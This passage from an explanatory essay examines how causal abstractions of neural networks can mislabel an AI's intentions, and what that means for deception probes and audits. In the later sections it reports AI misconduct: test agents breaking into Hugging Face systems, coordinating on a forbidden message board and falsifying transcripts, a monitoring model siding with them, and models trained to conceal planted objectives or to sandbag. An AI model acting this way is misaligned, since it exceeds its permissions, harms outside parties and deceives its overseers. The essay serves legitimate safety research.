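1. Run the network on the base (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so p = 0, q = 1 and the output is 0.01, meaning "not alike".
2. Run it on the source (1, 0, 0, 0) and record the two units paired with B1, which are 1 and 0.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite those two units with the recorded values. Now p = q = 1 and the output is 0, meaning "alike".
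4. Make the same change in the coarse model. The base has B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, and the source has B1 = 0. Setting B1 to 0 makes the two equal, so the coarse model also answers "alike".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs on which the two answers agree. Because it is an average, it can hide a rare but decisive error, and it compares only the outputs. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to find pairings, points out that such a pairing specifies how to intervene on the network but doesn't translate activations into values of the coarse variable.

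### Searching for a direction

Concepts in a trained network rarely have their own neurons. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers who trained a network on the matching task could not pair B1 and B2 with separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the activation space so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores a variable along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base activations are (1, 2), which have a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 in that direction. The source activations are (5, 0), with a component of 3. To swap the variable, we add the difference of 0.8 along the direction, which turns (1, 2) into (1.48, 2.64). The component at right angles stays at 0.4, so everything else the layer stores there is unchanged. In general, if the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new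 activations are:

base + R Rᵀ(source − base)

*Distributed alignment search* keeps the network's weights fixed and trains R so that the swaps make the network more likely to give the answer the coarse model predicts. The researcher has to choose the coarse model, the layer and the number of directions before the search, and then measures accuracy on input pairs that the search didn't use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

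### Several models at one layer

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They compared seven coarse models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable is one of the three numbers in three models, the sum of two numbers in another three, and the sum of all three numbers in the last. They searched for each variable in a 256-dimensional subspace at every layer.

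In the first four layers, the single-number models all have high accuracy, which suggests that the network has not yet added any numbers together. The model with the total is perfectly accurate in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, because a subspace of this size can carry everything about the input that affects the answer, in which case swapping it produces the source's answer. In these layers, accuracy therefore supports both a model that keeps a number separate and one that merges all three.

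In the middle layers, the partial sums are only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues infer that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. They propose a combined model that uses different intermediate variables depending on the input, and none for some inputs. On two tasks, the combined models explained more inputs than single models did at every level of accuracy.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which a pairing works. They draw a graph of inputs, connecting two if swaps in both directions give the predicted answer. A group of inputs that are nearly all connected to one another forms a "bucket" on which the coarse model holds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already used such graphs, with 1,000 examples each, to find the largest set on which a coarse model worked.

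In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(a and b) or c" from examples, with 99.7% accuracy. A search for the final answer found a subspace with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78, at a point where the network had not finished the calculation. The subspace tracked c, which could not be distinguished from the final answer in the main bucket of inputs because "a and b" was nearly always false there. Repeating the procedure revealed separate variables for "a and b" and for a. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes the formula in this form and not as the logically equivalent "(a or c) and (b or c)".

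Larger models showed similar patterns. One hypothesis was that Gemma-2-2B retrieves an item from a list of ten groups by the group's position. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for groups near the ends of the list. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace meant to represent a city's language had an overall accuracy of only 14.3%, but reached about 98% within the buckets for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. A single accuracy figure for either model would not have shown which inputs the pairing works on.

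### The wrong input as the cause

A pairing can also be perfect on all the tested inputs and still be wrong about the cause. In a known puzzle, a network has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy them, so X3 = X1 and X4 = X2. The output X5 copies X3, so only X1 affects the output. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the researchers test only (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Their coarse model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. They correctly pair Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but wrongly pair Y1 with X2. To test this on input (0, 0), they set X3 to 1. The network's output becomes 1 while X2 stays at 0, so the network's state maps to Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1 and Y3 = 1. The coarse model gives the same values if we start with Y1 = 0 and set Y2 to 1. The other tests also succeed, so the chain is a valid abstraction on these inputs, and it presents X2 as the cause of the output.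 The error shows up only on an input such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the coarse model predicts 0.

We don't need a new input to find the mistake here, because the wiring shows that X2 has no path to the output. This answers the objection that no test can rule out a surprise on untested inputs, since some other network will always agree on the tested ones and differ elsewhere. A researcher could prevent the false prediction by adding the condition "X1 = X2" to the coarse model, but the chain would still start from the wrong input.

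The same mistake can reverse a verdict of intention. For example, the network could be a sales assistant that sends a promotional message when its output is 1 and a plain message otherwise. X1 is 1 if the promotional message would cause a purchase that wouldn't otherwise happen, and X2 is 1 if it would cause a cancellation that wouldn't otherwise happen. X1 and X2 are always equal in the sales records. Under the behavioural definition, the assistant intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it switch to the plain message. Guaranteeing a purchase sets X1 to 0, because the promotional message can no longer cause it, and guaranteeing a cancellation sets X2 to 0 for the same reason.

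| Guaranteed | Input | Message the network sends | Coarse model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | Promotional | Promotional |
| The purchase | (0, 1) | Plain | Promotional |
| The cancellation | (1, 0) | Promotional | Plain |

The assistant intends the purchase and not the cancellation, but the coarse model reverses both verdicts. Pairing Y1 with X1 would have given the right verdicts and the same perfect score on the tested inputs. Two pairings with equal measured accuracy can therefore give opposite verdicts, at least when the test inputs are limited. Ordinary sales records are limited in this way because they contain no guaranteed outcomes.

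### Pairings of any shape

Researchers could widen the range of inputs, but they also have to decide which functions may pair a network's activations with the readable model's variables. Most use rotations because they assume that networks store concepts along straight directions. The theory of abstraction doesn't require this assumption, and some networks seem to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the pairing may use any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it.

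Besides requiring that the network solve the task, the theorem has four assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activations in every layer.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough function can work like a lookup table. It finds the input and returns activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires after the swap. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, which needs complete information about the network.

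They also tested trained pairings in practice on the matching task, comparing a coarse model that computes both matches with one that computes only the first match and then the answer. Both models' accuracy dropped sharply in the network's third layer when the pairings were rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer when they were flexible nonlinear functions. A third model, which only copied the first object, stayed at about 50% with both kinds of pairing. The theorem implies that a suitable pairing exists for this model too, but the search didn't find it.

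Flexible functions reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The clearest case involved sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Ana". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The flexible functions were 100% accurate on untrained models of every size, although an untrained model can't do the task, so the functions must have supplied the solution. Rotations, by contrast, became accurate only as the model learned the task.

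An auditor who can pair a network with algorithms without restriction could find almost any motive in it. If one algorithm chooses messages by the purchases they produce and another by the cancellations, and both always choose the same message, then under the theorem's assumptions the auditor can pair the network perfectly with either one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a pairing of any shape gives real control over the network, which is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system does in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, we would expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. Similarly, a pairing built from the network's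 own ways of processing information should extend to new inputs, while an artificial one probably won't.

Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their flexible pairings had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, but they did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even on untrained models. Generalisation is therefore a useful test only if the new inputs differ in the right way. For the sales assistant, the new inputs would have to include customers who buy without cancelling.

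Another response is to avoid searching for a pairing. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) simplifies a network by keeping some activations and replacing others. The map from the full network to the reduced one is fixed, so there is no flexible function to overfit. But the reduced model's variables are still activations, and someone who wants a verdict has to decide which of them represents the purchase.

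### Reading one fact and steering by another

Restricting pairings to linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. We add a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the network, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. We then choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb. Swapping in the value along this direction from another sentence carries over that subject's gender and changes the verb, so the model appears to choose its verbs by gender.

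They call the result a *parasite feature*. It joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the inputs form clusters that are tight enough and far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

The experiments used rotations followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to find a strong effect of the subject's gender on whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that no competent model of English follows. The variable sought in Llama-3.1-8B was more plausible. When the model adds 38 and 25, it might represent the carried 1 separately, in which case removing the 1 should change the answer from 63 to 53. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found it with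 high accuracy.

Two checks suggested that the feature was spurious. First, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Second, when the researchers deleted both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right. It had got 99.1% right before the deletion, and about 99.1% when they deleted random dimensions instead. They caution that networks can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

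The sale could produce a parasite feature because the cancellation accompanies the purchase but has no effect on utility. Suppose the assistant is a network that scores each message as 10A − D. One unit holds A, the predicted purchase, and another holds I, the predicted cancellation. The unit for I has no outgoing connection. The first pairing matches A and I with their own units. The second makes a linear change of variables, using I and K = A − I, so its coarse model has the score 10(I + K) − D.

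Both pairings are exact on every input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a one-to-one change of variables is itself an exact transformation, so it can't reduce the accuracy. But it does change the meaning of an intervention. In the second pairing, we set I while keeping the difference K fixed, so A has to change too.

| | First pairing | Second pairing |
|---|---|---|
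| Variables | A and I | I and K = A − I |
| Units changed by setting I | The one for I | Both |
| Plain message with the cancellation guaranteed | 0 | 10 |
| Interchange accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Assistant intends the cancellation | No | Yes |

The promotional message scores 9, so under the second pairing the guaranteed cancellation is enough to make the plain message as good. Both pairings read the cancellation from the same unit, and each has two variables, so neither is a coarser version of the other. Deleting the unit for I would reveal the problem with the second pairing, because no score would change.

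### When both pairings describe the network correctly

Deletion can't settle the matter if the network uses all the units. We can build such a case from the earlier example with a purchase A, a complaint B and a voucher V that makes up for the complaint. Let the network compute:

score = 10A − 9 × max(0, B − V) − D

This is the same utility as before, written in a form that a simple network can compute, so the promotional message still scores 9 and the plain one 0.

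One pairing gives A, B and V a unit each. The other merges the units for A and B into one variable and leaves V unchanged. Each coarse model correctly predicts the result of every swap its pairing allows, so both are 100% accurate on all inputs. To test for intention, we take the plain message as the base and the promotional one as the source. Swapping in an outcome is then equivalent to a guarantee, because both set the outcome to its value under the assistant's actual policy.

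| Swapped into the plain message | Score | At least 9? | Pairings that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 10 | Yes | Separate only |
| Voucher | 0 | No | Both |
| Purchase and complaint | 1 | No | Both |
| All three | 10 | Yes | Both |

As before, the voucher is a side-effect in the model with separate variables and intended in the model with the merged one, although it has the same unit and meaning in both. The merged pairing gets a perfect score, but the tests never swap the purchase alone, which would change its verdict.

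A researcher might therefore prefer the pairing that allows more swaps, provided it passes them all. That rule gives the better answer here, but on real networks the pairing that allows fewer swaps tends to be more accurate. Pîslar and colleagues observe that a model with no internal structure is trivially accurate, and that each added piece of structure adds chances for error. If the separate model scored 93% and the merged one 99%, a researcher who chose the higher score would reach the wrong verdict on the voucher.

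None of these experiments applied a definition of intention to the coarse models it compared, so these cases show only that opposite verdicts are possible. The closest evidence from trained networks is the spurious carry in Llama and the two matching algorithms that Sutter and colleagues fitted almost perfectly to one network. Neither network was choosing between policies, and the coarse models had no utility function. A direct test would need a network trained to pursue a known reward, two coarse models of how it scores its options, and swaps that correspond to guaranteed outcomes.

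## What this means for audits of trained systems

Auditors can apply the behavioural test of intention without interpreting a network's activations. Ward and colleagues applied it to two agents that play CoinRun and to GPT-4. They had to choose an outcome variable for each test, and each choice left out a distinction.

| System | Outcome guaranteed | Behaviour afterwards | Distinction left out |
|---|---|---|---|
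| CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the far right | The coin | Still ran to the end | Whether the coin was no reason or one of several |
| CoinRun agent trained with coins in many places | The coin | Stopped running to the end | The coin and the reward for collecting it |
| GPT-4, told to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting | The word and the completed task |
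| GPT-4, asked about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommended aspirin | Seeking help and receiving it |
| GPT-4, asked to translate instructions for an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refused | The user's knowledge and the mention of the explosive |

An agent can want the coin and still keep running after someone guarantees it. Suppose the coin and the end of the level are each worth 1 to the agent, and the journey subtracts 0.5. In a standard level, running to the end gives 1.5. Staying put gives 1 if we guarantee only one of the two outcomes and 2 if we guarantee both. The agent therefore intends both, yet it still runs to the end when we guarantee only the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that auditors should in theory check every minimal set of outcomes that contains the coin, which is infeasible in practice. However, the real agent also ignored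 coins placed elsewhere, and an agent that valued the coin would have made a short detour for it.

In a further dialogue, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to the banana. Ward and colleagues kept the means ("monkey") and the end ("banana") as separate variables, so they could attribute to GPT-4 an intention to bring about each. But the user said "monkey" in reply to GPT-4's hint, so that outcome was not guaranteed independently of what GPT-4 did. A stricter test would compare this dialogue with one in which the user mentions a monkey at the start.

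### One score for many kinds of deception

Behavioural tests require an auditor to rerun the system under altered conditions, whereas a linear probe needs only a weighted sum of the activations from a single run. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies deception probes that follow a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors. The researchers give a language model the same factual statement under two system prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They train the probe to identify from the activations which prompt the model was given. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

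The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the 2025 probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. When they trained a probe with the same prompts on Google's Gemma 2 9B, it averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 when the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.518 for deliberate underperformance. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

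The coarse model behind such a probe has one variable with two values, "honest" and "deceptive". Natarajan and colleagues split the second value into 16 types, such as bluffing and concealment, and wrote a pair of prompts for each. The best of these probes for each dataset averaged 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. They picked the winners after seeing the results, which inflates the first figure. In a fairer test, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, and it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The 16 types are not fully separate, since probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores.

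Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But an intention in the formal sense requires an outcome, an alternative policy and a comparison of utilities, and the probes' training uses none of these. An auditor could not tell from a high score on the sales assistant's promotional message whether the assistant intended the purchase or the cancellation.

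An example from Natarajan and colleagues shows a harmful merger. A system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to stress safety, even if this means omitting information. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The general probe classified this answer as deceptive, and the probe for overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may react to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. If so, its single variable combines misleading a listener with departing from a role.

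### Labels that are already too coarse

Researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive to score a deception detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are missing for strategic deception, where a system sets out to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They describe three distinctions that existing labels tend to blur.

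One distinction is between a strategy and a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. We could find out more by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, and it may do so without trying to influence what Alice believes. A transcript of the wrong answer isn't enough to label it a strategy or a reflex, because the label depends on what the model would have done in other circumstances.

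Another distinction is between a character and the system that writes its lines. In a MASK scenario, the model plays a guard who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the guard's posture and steady voice between assurances that all was well. The guard deceives the president, but Gemini may simply have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. All but Gemma rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users.

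A statement can also be mislabeled as a lie when the model's belief has changed. When the researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, labeling its statements by comparison with its usual answer would count a sincere mistake as a lie. Leaving out the certificate in the insurance example is the same kind of error.

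A detector with a nearly perfect score may therefore be good at finding reflexes, fiction, or both. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether it would work on strategic deception, though they don't claim it would fail.

### Models with planted objectives

Auditing exercises avoid part of this problem by training the model to have an objective the organizers already know. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one by Marks and co-authors, who trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores responses during training) and to conceal this objective. Several teams that hadn't been told the objective identified it and the biases. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

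This exercise distinguishes between an end, which is a high score from the reward model, and the habits that serve it. This matters for a verdict of intention because, if we could guarantee the high score, a model that pursued it would have no reason to keep the habits, while a model that had merely acquired the habits would keep them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questions a model and submits ten guesses. Another language model decides whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a helper model that writes many passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations helped with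 some models, but steering the activations towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

The coarse model here has a single variable, the name of the behaviour. A system that flatters users to win their approval counts the same as one that flatters from habit, so a correct guess is not a verdict of intention. The score also doesn't penalise the nine other guesses, each of which might be a false accusation. Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a system to show a behaviour may produce a reflex instead of a strategy, so researchers can't assume a motive and have to check a planted belief as they would any other.

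### Understanding the scorer or stealing the answers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also judges that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the automated scorer that would mark their tasks, not stealing answer keys.

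A model can express this judgement only if it has separate variables for learning how the scorer works and for obtaining answers. A security log might merge the two by recording only that agents gained access to private data. We can treat the agents' expectations as we treated the sale. Suppose an agent expects the attack to bring both knowledge of the scorer, worth 10, and answers, and that joining lowers its payoff by 1. The invented numbers below show the value of staying out under each guarantee.

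| Guaranteed while the agent stays out | Answers worth 0 (joining gives 9) | Answers worth 2 (joining gives 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the scorer | 10, enough | 10, not enough |
| Answers | 0, not enough | 2, not enough |
| Both | 10, but the knowledge suffices | 12, enough |

If the answers are worth nothing to the agent, it intends only to learn about the scorer. If they are worth a little, it also intends to obtain them, although knowledge of the scorer is still worth five times as much. The formal definition has no equivalent of "mainly", so METR's judgement fits either case. If a single merged variable represents access to the data, the agent intends to obtain the answers in both cases.

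The incident provided roughly half of a behavioural test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required well before the attack, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible by the permitted method. The agents joined the attack even though they already had answers, which suggests that the need for answers does not fully explain why they joined. The other half of the test would be to tell similar agents exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still attack. METR could not try this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

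The judgement also depends on modelling the evaluation as the agents believed it to be. OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. In an accurate model of the evaluation, knowledge of the scorer would not have improved an agent's chance of passing. It was a reason to attack only given what the agents believed.

METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they wanted to help their peers, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A causal model in which each agent's utility is its own score would miss this reason. "The attack" is also a merged variable, since it combines the decisions of some 700 agents whose reasons may have differed.

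METR is unusually open about its sources of error. Its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and an instance of the same model had sided with the agents it was analysing. These limits make the judgement about motive less certain than the record of what the agents did, but they don't refute that judgement.

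### What a clean result is worth

Leaving an outcome out of a model can erase an intention but not create one, at least when there are two policies and no randomness. An audit with too few variables will therefore tend to miss intentions. The choice of scenarios has a similar effect. In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37.

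We can estimate how much a clean result should reassure us. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit never accuses an innocent model. If the audit finds 35.5% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to 6.7%. If it finds 58%, the probability falls to 4.5%. This calculation favours the audit because it ignores the ten guesses.

Audits can still help clear a system by this standard, because a clean result is stronger evidence when auditors are more likely to find what is there. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. At that rate, a clean result would lower the probability to 1.5%. But Sheshadri and colleagues found much smaller gains on models trained on demonstrations, and an auditor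 of a real system usually won't know how the system learned a hidden behaviour. Evidence about structure can be stronger, because if the detailed model has no path from an outcome to the system's utility, the outcome is a side-effect however many scenarios the auditor left out.

### Splitting a verdict before assigning blame

Merging a reason with a side-effect can make the side-effect appear intended. An auditor who finds that a system intended a combined outcome should test the parts separately before blaming anyone for any one of them. In the sale, this means guaranteeing the purchase without the cancellation, and in the Hugging Face case, separating the scorer from the answers.

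Splitting the verdict changes the grounds for blame without necessarily reducing the amount, because people can be to blame for side-effects too. A company, or anyone else, could describe any harm finely enough to make it a side-effect, as the terror bomber does with his victims' deaths, but that wouldn't automatically excuse them.

Splitting also takes time, and some decisions can't wait for it. Nobody needs to know why agents are attacking a company before cutting off their access. But preventing another attack does require knowing why, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, removing impossible tasks or explaining the scoring might have removed much of their incentive. Better protection for the answers would have done little, since they already had them.

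### What a report should state, and the cost

A verdict of intention or deception is incomplete without the information needed to reproduce it. For the automated deception check by Sahbane and colleagues, that information includes the causal game, both agents' policies, a reference policy, the roles of signaller and target, and the proposition at issue. The check tests every setting. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in two small games the signaller learned the best honest policy. The check's verdict is exact, but only for the game as written. If the game merges two of the target's decisions, the check will give an equally exact verdict about the merged version.

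In their report on a trained system, auditors should list the outcome variables and alternative policies, and state how large an error in the utilities or predicted behaviour would reverse the verdict. They should then split at least the outcomes that matter most to the people affected and repeat the test. If the verdict changes, they should publish both versions.

The cost can be high. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, mostly to read what had already happened. Testing every setting quickly becomes impossible, since 20 independent yes-or-no facts give over a million settings. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling the settings, but this can miss rare deceptions. In their second game, the signaller gains from deceiving only 10% of the time, so a random sample of 20 settings has a 12% chance of including none where deception pays off.

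If no guarantee makes the alternative worse for the agent, an auditor can search the sets of outcomes with fewer tests. With ten outcomes, the auditor would guarantee each one alone, then all ten, then each set of nine, which takes 21 tests instead of 1,023. If an outcome suffices alone, the agent intends it, provided the alternative isn't good enough with nothing guaranteed. If all ten suffice but a set of nine doesn't, the agent intends the outcome left out. These tests can miss intended outcomes, so they can't establish that an outcome is a side-effect. For example, if any two of three benefits would suffice, the agent intends all three, but the tests don't reveal it because one benefit alone isn't enough and leaving one out still leaves two.

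A critic could also ask where the splitting should stop. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Beyond some point, a finer model would draw distinctions that the system's behaviour doesn't settle. It is reasonable to stop when no available intervention can separate two outcomes, or when separating them wouldn't change anyone's decision. Auditors should report which of these reasons applied.

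### Whether behavioural evidence makes the problem unimportant

Some auditors may prefer to leave intentions out of their audits. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and correct flattery without deciding whether a model means to deceive. They also suggest directly measuring whether a model behaves differently when the test is more obvious. If an auditor knew what a system would do in every situation, a verdict of intention would seem to add nothing.

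This is a good argument for problems like flattery. But an auditor never sees every situation, and has to choose variables to decide which situations to test. A behavioural audit that always placed the coin at the end of the level would have missed the difference between the two CoinRun agents, even if it made no use of the concept of intention.

Auditors also want to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether the agents would have gone further under different circumstances. METR's August investigation did not cover that question. Auditors can't answer it from a record of the attack alone, because agents that wanted to understand the scorer could have left the same record as agents that wanted the answers, though the two would stop for different reasons.
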